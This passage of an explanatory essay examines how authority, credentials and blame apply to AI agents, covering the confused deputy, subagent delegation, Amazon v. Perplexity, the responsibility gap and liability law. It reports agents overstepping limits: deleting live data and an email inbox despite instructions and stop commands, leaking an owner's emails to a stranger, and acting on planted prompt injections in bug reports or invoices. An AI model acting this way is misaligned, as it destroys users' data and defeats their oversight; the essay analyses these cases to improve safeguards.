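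The duty of loyalty does not transfer well from human representatives to AI agents. A human representative has a legal duty to act for the principal's benefit, so the principal doesn't have to spell out every exception. People who break that duty may lose their job or have to pay damages. Kolt doubts that such incentives would work on AI agents, which are not necessarily motivated by money and often fail through incompetence rather than bad motives. A deployer therefore has to spell out more than an employer does, and has more reason to limit what the agent's credentials allow.

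### The confused deputy

Limits on credentials can fail when an agent acts on a request from someone who has less access than the agent. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

The compiler ran on a computer that many customers shared. The operating system let it write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the customers' billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

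The compiler was a deputy for two parties, and it used the power it held on behalf of the computer's operator to carry out a customer's request. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a credential that identifies one resource and gives access to it. Customers would have to supply a capability for the output file, which they could do only for files they could open themselves.

Like the compiler in Hardy's example, Ash used its own access on behalf of someone who lacked it when it sent a stranger the text of nine of its owner's emails. The agent that read Cline's bug reports was in the same position, because a stranger could exploit its access by filing a report. Cline could have applied Hardy's remedy by giving that agent only the access that any member of the public has, such as reading the code and posting a comment.

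An agent that serves its owner and strangers in the same session is harder to protect, because the harness can't trace with certainty whose text led to a particular tool call. The harness could remove the owner's credentials as soon as any outside text enters the context, but an assistant whose main job is answering email would then lose access to the mailbox when it opened the first message.

The agent in the PocketOS case could use any credential it found, whatever the credential was for. Hardy's confused deputy has a similar weakness, but PocketOS was not a confused deputy case in his sense, because no outsider asked for anything.

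### Narrowing authority at each handover

AI agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents. A human representative generally may not appoint a subagent to do part of the work without the principal's consent. Kolt sets out the two exceptions in the Restatement. The representative may appoint one if they reasonably believe, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. They may also do so in an emergency when they must act to protect the principal and cannot reach them.

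A deployer who turns on a feature that lets one agent start others has presumably agreed to subagents, but not necessarily to giving each of them every credential. The emergency exception should rarely apply to software, because most agents can stop and wait without making anything worse. Under the Restatement, a representative who appoints a subagent is also responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software cannot bear that responsibility, so the deployer has to control delegation to subagents in advance.

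Suppose an office manager asks a coordinating agent to send reminders about unpaid March invoices. The coordinating agent starts a lookup agent to find the invoices and a mailing agent to send the reminders. Twelve customers owe money.

| Who | Can read | Can do | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | All invoices and customer records | Email customers, issue refunds | When the manager leaves the job |
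| Coordinating agent | March invoices and contact details | Email customers about March invoices | At the end of the day |
| Lookup agent | March invoices and contact details | Nothing else | After an hour |
| Mailing agent | The list of 12 addresses | Send each address one approved reminder | After an hour |

No agent should receive more than the one that appointed it has to give:

**Subagent's authority ⊆ coordinating agent's authority ⊆ manager's authority**

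The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The two subagents' limits differ because their jobs do, and neither needs everything the coordinating agent has.

Now suppose that the manager's credential passes unchanged to all three agents. The lookup agent, which only needs to read, can then issue refunds. If a customer has planted an instruction in an invoice, the lookup agent may carry it out and send the customer money. With the narrower credentials, the same text could at worst corrupt the list and send a few reminders to the wrong addresses. The manager has agreed to the same task in both versions, so the agents' authority is the same, but in this version their permission extends far beyond it.

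The service that receives the requests has to enforce these limits, because planted text may override a limit that exists only in an agent's instructions. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has proposed "Delegation Capability Tokens". Each token would state what the next agent may do, based on the task above it. A signed record of each handover would let others check the limits later.

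Narrow credentials can block legitimate work. If someone filed a March invoice under April, the lookup agent cannot read it and has to request more access. People who often run into this problem will tend to grant a broad credential and stop thinking about it.

### Taking authority back

A principal can normally end a representative's authority at any time, and it ends once the representative has notice. But an AI agent may carry on after the user has told it to stop.

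Huang recounts how Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't take action until I tell you to". But it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut down the process herself.

Yue had never authorised the agent to delete anything, so there was no authorisation for her to withdraw. The agent did have technical permission to delete, and her messages did not change that. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction. Anthropic warns that something similar can happen when a harness summarises a long session.

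A stop command can fail in at least two ways. The harness may hold a new message until the current run ends, so the model doesn't receive it in time. Or the message may enter the context and the model may output another tool call anyway. Huang does not establish which happened to Yue. An investigator would want to know, because the first would be a fault in the harness and the second would involve the model's behaviour.

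An agent can ignore a message telling it to stop, but it cannot continue once someone ends its process or cancels its credential. If the agent reads email, for example, the user may be able to cancel its access in the email provider's settings. The owner has to cancel the right credential, though, which Cline failed to do.

Subagents make an agent even harder to stop. Kolt cites a warning by Chan and colleagues that stopping an agent may also require acting against the subagents it has created. If the office manager shut down the coordinating agent, the mailing agent could keep sending reminders until its own credential expired. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage when nobody knows how many subagents are running.

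### Amazon v. Perplexity

Sometimes the user agrees to what an agent does, but the owner of the system it uses does not. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an agent called the Assistant, which users asked to shop on Amazon through their own accounts. Amazon objected, even though the users had consented and their accounts worked.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon's lawyer then demanded that Perplexity stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law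 against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered Amazon's refusal decisive, whether or not users had given the Assistant permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

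At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as one in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. He added that much depended on finding the right analogy.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, but not because it saw the user as handing over a key. The law firm WSGR sets out how the court understood the technology:

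1. The browser runs on the user's computer and retrieves a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next on the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. It ruled out the Assistant because the statute applies to people, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they followed the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

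The court therefore did not decide that a user's consent overrides a website's refusal. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it had ruled against a company that kept using Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. McCarthy explains that the judges treated the Amazon case differently because the users reached Amazon through their own computers. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacted Amazon from its maker's servers, even if the user had given it the same instructions.

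The judges ruled only on "access" under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A customer's contract with Amazon may therefore limit what the customer can authorise an agent to do. In a comment on McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says this leaves users legally exposed. He sees a risk that people would have to check whether they have permission to use each website, but accepts that server operators need some way to keep out hostile visitors.

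Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place.

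*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This factual dispute could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on how the companies' computers communicated.

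The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's assistant Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Constantin quotes Meta's earlier assurance that Muse cannot see passwords and uses them from secure storage. That would keep passwords from leaking, but an agent that can log in may still be able to do whatever the account allows.

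Amazon's block removes the agent's permission, whatever the courts decide about authority. The block works only if Amazon can recognise the agent, so the dispute over whether agents must identify themselves may matter as much in practice as the dispute over consent.

### Approving commands and approving outcomes

The user of a shopping agent can at least see what it is about to buy. Huang argues that with longer tasks, people give their approval at the wrong level. A user describes a task in ordinary language and the harness asks for approval of single commands, but the harm comes from the combined result of many commands. He writes that a record might show forty-seven approvals without showing what they lead to. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying the level at which it must work.

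Huang's own examples only partly support this. Lemkin's freeze prohibited the command that deleted his database, and Yue had told her agent to take no action. In both cases, an enforced check on the single command would have been enough. The same is true of PocketOS, where one request did all the damage.

The argument works better for the invoice reminders. Suppose the manager lets the lookup agent read private notes about customers and lets the mailing agent write its own messages. A reviewer could reasonably approve each permission separately, but together they allow the agents to email one customer's private notes to another. With 47 commands there are 1,081 pairs, before counting longer sequences, so nobody could check every combination by hand. A rule that no text from the notes may leave the company would be easier to enforce, because it applies to the data whatever commands the agents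 use.

Huang favours having users approve the desired result before work starts. He draws on Google DeepMind's proposal that nobody should assign a task unless software can verify its outcome. He argues that users who cannot formally specify the outcome have granted a licence rather than delegated a task. That seems too strict, because people constantly delegate work whose result they cannot specify. Agency law deals with this by requiring the agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask the principal.

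Checking only the outcome can also miss harm. If the test-fixing agent made every test pass but deleted a colleague's folder while doing so, software that verified the tests would report success. To catch the deletion, the programmer would have had to specify what the agent must leave unchanged, and few people would think to mention a folder unrelated to the task.

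## Who can fairly be held responsible

A human contractor who deleted PocketOS's live data without asking or checking what the volume held would deserve much of the blame. If software cannot deserve blame, the share a contractor would have borne either passes to the people and companies behind the agent or falls on nobody. Philosophers were arguing about this long before language-model agents existed. The argument depends on what people must have been able to do and know before others can fairly blame them.

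### Control and knowledge

People are normally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* divides control into contributing to the outcome and being free to act differently. Ignorance excuses someone only if it is itself excusable. A pharmacist who hands out the wrong drug because she didn't read the label can't defend herself by saying she didn't know what was in the bottle.

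| Party in the PocketOS case | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (deployer) | Where the token was, and whether a recent copy of the data existed elsewhere | Crane says he did not know the token could delete storage; Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| Railway (infrastructure provider) | Types of token, speed of deletion, location of backups | What each token could do, and that the API deleted at once while the website waited |
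| Cursor (agent maker) | Standing instructions, guardrails, approval prompts | Earlier failures of its guardrails, according to Crane |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Training of the model | That coding agents had deleted live data before, since the press had covered the Replit case |
| Rental companies and their customers | Nothing that mattered here | Nothing that mattered here |

PocketOS could have moved the token, but Crane says the company did not know how much the token could do. Railway knew what the token could do, but not that PocketOS had left it where an agent would find it. If people were responsible only when they controlled and knew about the whole chain of events, nobody at either company would be responsible.

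That standard is too strict, because people are often responsible for their own part in something they could not fully predict. By the looser standard, the case against Railway is fairly strong. It already delayed deletions on its website, so it had recognised the danger, and it could have added the same delay to the API. Its excuse is that programmers' scripts relied on immediate deletion. The case against PocketOS is weaker if Crane could be excused for not knowing what the token allowed. Cursor and Anthropic are harder to judge because neither has publicly explained why the agent behaved as it did.

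Attackers are easier to judge. Whoever published the altered version of Cline's tool did so deliberately and presumably knew what it would install.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that neither standard can work for machines that learn. The best-known argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
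2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual, written or unwritten, that describes how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility with it. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
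4. Nobody else has enough control either, so some harms have nobody who is justly responsible for them.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so these harms will keep happening.

Matthias gives the example of an office-tower lift that learns from traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but could not have predicted or prevented this delay.

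**Control as a requirement.** In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener rejects the first step. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the driver is not to blame but still owes the parents an answer. The driver should acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything the obligation required.

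If an autonomous lorry hits someone, its software engineers, testers and users may all meet these two conditions, so Kiener sees an "abundance" of responsibility instead of a gap. His view is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Kiener admits he has no conclusive argument, but says his view best explains why it would be wrong for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck.

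Matthias counts people as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves or if others may fairly resent or praise them. Kiener's reply addresses only the first condition. Applied to PocketOS, it still implies that if Cursor was obliged to guard against such deletions, as its advertised "Destructive Guardrails" suggest, Cursor owes the people affected an explanation even if it did nothing wrong.

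People can control things they cannot predict, which the second step leaves out when it treats an accurate description of the machine's behaviour as the source of the operator's control. The owner of an excitable dog does not know when it will lunge, but can keep it on a lead. Similarly, a deployer who gives an agent a read-only credential knows, without predicting its commands, that it cannot use that credential to delete anything.

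Matthias's third step, which concerns learning during use, fits most current agents only loosely, because a language model usually stays the same while people use it and a harness's memory files are ordinary text that a deployer can read. An agent's next step is still hard to predict, but a kind of harm is much easier to foresee than a particular command. After the Replit deletion, a careful company could foresee that a coding agent with access to live data might delete that data.

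**The choice to deploy.** The strongest reply, which concerns the fourth step, is that someone controls the decision to put an unpredictable system to work. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Matthias considers a similar case in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this a different point because selling a risky lift is not the same as stranding the executive.

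Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision works only if that decision was a bad one. Suppose a deployer has good reason to use an agent, limits its access and keeps separate backups, but the agent still causes harm in a way nobody would have guessed. The decision to use the agent was then reasonable, and the harm looks like an accident. Matthias himself accepts that nobody is responsible for some ordinary accidents, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and that society shares the cost.

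This reply closes only part of the gap. If a careful company's human contractor recklessly deletes a client's data, the client can blame the contractor, but if the company's AI agent does the same, the client has nobody to blame for that choice. The client may still get compensation and a better system, but not an apology from whoever did it. PocketOS is a poor example of this remaining gap, because several parties could have taken fairly ordinary precautions.

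**Using the machines anyway.** The fifth step overlooks options between using a machine freely and giving it up. Matthias gives a good example of a case without such options, a system that detects lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Requiring an expert check there would defeat the system's purpose. But a company that runs a coding agent usually has someone who could check a deletion. If it skips the check to save time, it has chosen speed over control. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

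### When several people are partly responsible

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions of control and knowledge, whereas in the problem of many hands several people each meet them for part of what happened.

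An investigator can tell the two apart by asking whether each party could and should have acted differently. If the answer is clearly yes for any party, that party bears some responsibility, even if every share is small. PocketOS looks like a case of many hands. The formal degrees of responsibility don't settle which it is, because they measure how each condition contributed to the outage, not whether anyone was at fault.

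The problem of many hands and a true responsibility gap need different remedies. When many parties contribute to a harm, each may blame the others, and clear duties and good records make this harder to do. They would not help with a true gap, where an investigator could know everything that happened and still find nobody to blame.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a situation that seems to fall between the two. In automated systems that test and release code written by agents, people with the authority to approve changes follow the correct procedure, but agents produce changes faster than anyone can understand them. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that responsibility cannot be attributed, because nobody has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it.

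Suppose agents submit 300 changes a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours, so one reviewer cannot do it, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for missing a dangerous change. The reviewer's manager could have done the same arithmetic and known, without understanding any single change, that most would go unchecked. The manager is therefore responsible for the missed change, unless the manager had no say over the number of agents or the number of reviewers.

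### Blaming the nearest person

The reviewer in that example may get the blame anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little real control takes blame that belongs partly or wholly to others, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

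In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was supposed to take over in an emergency, but a briefing on agentic AI by George Mason University (2026) says she could not do so in practice. However, US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. She was partly at fault, but it would have been unfair to blame her alone.

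A similar question arose over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported two months later, citing four people familiar with the outage, that it lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

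In a public response, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, that no customers had asked about the interruption, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. But the newspaper also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their users, and that the engineer did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes. A senior AWS employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that the other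 outage happened within AWS.

Whether this was a moral crumple zone depends on whether Amazon blamed the engineer and whether the cause was beyond the engineer's control.

Amazon did not name anyone, and the reports do not mention any punishment. "User error" could refer to the engineer who ran Kiro or to whoever set up the access controls. Many readers will take it to mean the engineer, because that is the person who used the tool.

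The engineer probably controlled whether Kiro ran without supervision. Engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", according to the senior employee, and anyone who turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation would bear some responsibility for that. Other causes seem to have been the company's decisions. Employees do not usually set their own permissions, and the phrase "broader than expected" suggests that this engineer may not have known how broad they were. The company also decided when changes needed a second person's approval, as it showed by making peer review mandatory afterwards. It was also encouraging staff to use AI tools, with managers setting a goal of 80% weekly use and tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

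The label "user error" therefore fits only in part. The engineer may have made a real mistake, but the outage also depended on Amazon's permissions and approval rules. Amazon's argument that the same thing could have happened with a manual action does not clear the agent, because it does not show that a person with those permissions would have deleted the environment. The broad permissions and Kiro's choice could both be but-for causes.

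Amazon was the deployer, agent maker and infrastructure provider in this case, so it had no other company to blame. Because it sells Kiro, it also had a reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve AI. A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after further outages. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was again a user's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

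### The case against deployers and the case against vendors

Many programmers who commented on PocketOS blamed the company. The best argument for their view is that the deployer alone decides to use an agent near its own data, and it benefits if the work goes well. It can also search its files for old tokens and keep a separate backup. A company that gives software broad access should expect that the software may misuse that access, just as an employee might press the wrong key. On this view, the agent is only a tool, so it is a mistake to blame it.

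This argument is strong when the deployer knew what access it was giving the agent, but weaker for PocketOS, which did not knowingly give that access. It also supports blaming PocketOS more for the missing backup than for the deletion.

Others blame the vendors for making the dangerous option the easiest one. One change to Railway's API now protects all of its customers, whereas each customer acting alone would have had to discover the danger. Vendors also see failures across many customers, so they can spot patterns more easily. If the easiest way to use a product gives ordinary, busy customers more access than they need, as Abdelwahab conceded was true of Railway's, calling each resulting accident a user's error is unconvincing.

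Vendors cannot make every choice for their customers, and many customers turn off approval prompts. A vendor that provides a safe default and explains the risk has a good defence when a customer removes the protection. Railway could not use this defence for the lack of a delay in the API, because customers had no delay to turn off.

Burgess would divide responsibility between these parties by his Downstream Principle, which holds receivers responsible for what they accept. He bases it on the axiom that no party can make promises on behalf of another. For example, someone who throws a ball cannot guarantee a catch, because the catcher decides whether to catch it.

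The rule's main attraction is that it holds each party responsible for its own decisions. It also protects vendors less than it first seems to. Railway was the receiver when the agent sent its delete request, and Burgess holds the receiving service responsible for allowing access. PocketOS was the receiver when it accepted Railway's service and terms, and again when it chose to use Cursor, so both companies are answerable for different decisions.

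The rule works badly when the receiver cannot really judge or refuse what it gets. Burgess says the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain, and that accepting a product's terms transfers responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs. But he admits that people often accept terms with "only half a thought". The rental companies accepted PocketOS's service with no way to inspect its tokens, and their customers had even less choice. Burgess partly deals with this by requiring the agent's owner to protect end users and clean up harm to third parties. This duty is sensible, but it comes from the owner's power over other people rather than from who received what.

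Other writers object to calling the agent the decider. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, criticises saying that systems "decide" and agents "go rogue", as if the software were a disobedient employee. Such language can hide the people who wrote the instructions and granted access. For example, Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", which drew attention away from his company's API. Brinsa cites Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

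These writers are right that "the agent did it" is an incomplete answer, but it can still be true. Nobody asked for the PocketOS deletion, and a report that left out the agent's choice would also leave out a possible fault in the model or harness. Amazon's statement about Kiro shows that blaming "user error" can hide a company's decisions just as well as blaming the agent can.

### Blaming the agent itself

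People blame someone to get an explanation or an apology, to discourage a repetition, or to express that what happened was wrong. An agent can write an explanation or apology, but it has nothing to repair the damage with. A developer may prevent a repetition by retraining the model, or a deployer by no longer using it, but no one has to think the agent deserved it.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that AI systems cannot be responsible because they lack moral understanding and the capacity to intend and repair harm. They warn that treating AI as responsible can let designers and institutions off. They also think it is a mistake to dismiss public anger at an AI system as scapegoating, because the anger can show where to look for a human failure. They describe three kinds of complaint:

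- **Ignorance:** people do not understand how the system produced its result, which suggests that its makers explained too little.
- **Diminished control:** people could not overrule or stop the system, which suggests that its design took too much authority away from them.
- **Condemnation:** people think the system did something that should never happen, which suggests that those who built or deployed it allowed a serious breach of shared norms.

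Yue's complaint that she could not stop her email agent would be a complaint about diminished control. Crane's complaint was partly condemnation, because the agent had done something he thought its safeguards ruled out.

The classification gives investigators a place to start, but the article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the kind of complaint reliably identifies the right failure. The public can also be wrong about the basic facts. If TV4 is right that AI did not delete its reality series, the people who were angry at an AI agent in October 2026 were reacting only to what they had read.

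Burgess is more open to holding agents responsible. He suggests that, as agents become more complex, society might treat them first as artefacts, then like minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. He would extend responsibility to agents where tracing it to people becomes impractical. That rule is risky at present because companies often control the records needed for tracing, so those that kept poor records could benefit from the difficulty they created.

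### Whom people blame in experiments

People assign blame to AI systems, whatever philosophers conclude, and psychologists can measure how they do it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies in which participants from the UK and the US read a short story about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts and caused millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the harm, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the harm would have been without each party.

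In the first study, 50 people read about a user, Henry Brown, who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI chose to hack a bank. On average, participants gave the AI a causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. For blame, they gave the AI 78.4 and Brown 45.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had specified. When Brown told the AI to get the money by hacking the bank, the result reversed. Participants gave him a higher mean causal rating than the AI, and a mean blame rating of 86.7 compared with the AI's 47.4. In another version, the AI set its own goal of gaining influence and then hacked the bank to pay for it. The ratings were close to those from when Brown asked only for money. Participants seem to have cared who chose the hacking but not much about who chose the goal behind it.

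The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Who did what | Mean causal rating, human | Mean causal rating, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking (first study) | 42.2 | 80.4 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking (second study) | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Human orders hacking, AI does it | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| AI sets its own goal and chooses hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |
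| AI orders hacking, human does it | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92.2 | 25.3 |

The paper also gives slightly different means for the last two rows, but the pattern is the same. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher in either role. When the instruction was harmless, they gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack, but humans still got higher ratings than AIs for the same behaviour. A human who chose to hack scored 92.2, compared with 79.5 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest this may be because people see an AI as less free to refuse an order, but they did not measure perceived control directly.

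A fourth study added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat its competitors even though its tests showed that the AI could attack banks. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user, though less blameworthy. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer and the AI similar causal ratings.

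Adding the developer barely changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money. The user's ratings fell even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should, if anything, have raised them. Different groups of people gave the ratings in separate studies, so something else could explain some of the difference.

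The last study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the mean causal rating was 78.4 for the tool, 68.7 for the model and 25.0 for the user. In the second study, where the story described the AI as one system, the user's rating was 50.9. Describing the AI in more detail halved the user's rating, even though the user's request was equally harmless in both stories.

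Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible when the AI had acted autonomously. But Matthias's argument concerns whom people can *justly* hold responsible. If he is right, participants who blame a developer for an unpredictable act may be blaming someone unfairly, as in a moral crumple zone. The experiments cannot show whether Matthias is right, and Carro and Lagnado describe their approach as descriptive.

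The fifth study gives a reason not to treat such ratings as a guide to who deserves blame. An account of PocketOS that mentions "the AI" and one that distinguishes Claude from Cursor may lead readers to different views of Crane, though he did the same things in both. The stories' wording may also matter, since participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", language of the kind Brinsa objects to. In real incidents, people often dispute whether that description is accurate.

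The ratings are more useful for predicting how a jury or the public might react. They suggest that a deployer who gave an agent a harmless task could reduce its share of the blame by emphasising how freely the agent acted and how many other companies were involved. That deployer might still have contributed to the harm by leaving a powerful token in a readable file.

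## How the law assigns the loss

Suppose one of the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS lost $100,000 in the outage and wants compensation. The company might persuade a court that several companies made mistakes and still recover very little, because the law limits who has to pay for lost business.

| Possible defendant | Contract with the rental company? | Most likely claim | Main obstacle |
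|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (deployer) | Yes | It did not provide the service it promised | Any cap or exclusion in its terms |
| Railway (infrastructure provider) | No | It let one request delete everything at once | Usually no duty to protect strangers from lost income |
| Cursor (agent maker) | No | Its guardrails did not stop the command | The same, plus proof that better guardrails would have worked |
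| Anthropic (model developer) | No | Its model chose to delete the volume | The same, plus proof that better training would have changed the choice |

Few disputes about harm from AI had reached the courts by July 2026, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Lawyers therefore have to predict how older rules will apply. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce did this for English law in a statement on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the group, and the Ministry of Justice supports it, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2026). The statement binds no court. Its main conclusion is that existing contract and tort law will govern most cases, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *AI and liability* (2026).

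### What the contracts decide

The rental company's simplest claim is against PocketOS, because the two have a contract. If PocketOS promised a working reservation system, failing to provide one breaks that promise, and the rental company may not need to prove that anyone was careless.

Business software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay. One common term caps compensation at a year's fees, and another excludes lost profits. If the rental company paid $300 a month, the cap would reduce its $100,000 claim to $3,600. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, but a business that accepted a cap cannot rely on a court to remove it.

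PocketOS could try to recover its own losses, and anything it paid its customers, from Railway and Cursor. Its contracts with them may also cap liability, so a company in the middle of the chain can owe its customers more than it can recover from its suppliers.

The law firm Slaughter and May points out that contracts between an AI provider and its user will often settle who bears a loss, but that the question is harder where no contract exists. The rental company never agreed to Railway's, Cursor's or Anthropic's terms, so the liability caps in those terms may not bind it. But it also has no contract with those companies to enforce, so it must rely on tort law.

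Companies also try to place losses on people who use agents. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). That warning may not settle every dispute, because consumer law can limit the losses a bank may pass on to its customers.

### What a negligence claim must show

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss falls within the scope of the defendant's liability.

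The first requirement is the hardest for the rental company to meet. People generally owe others a duty to take reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property. American law imposes no such general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. The limit exists partly because one failure can cost many people money. The PocketOS outage, for example, affected rental companies, their customers, and perhaps hotels that those customers never reached.

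The rental company could argue that its deleted bookings were damaged property. Courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose, and the bookings were in PocketOS's database, not the rental company's.

Under English law, someone who has taken on responsibility for another's interests can owe them a duty to prevent economic loss. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that supplying software updates could support such a duty for an application's developer. That might help PocketOS in a claim against Cursor, but it would be less help to a rental company that had no dealings with Cursor.

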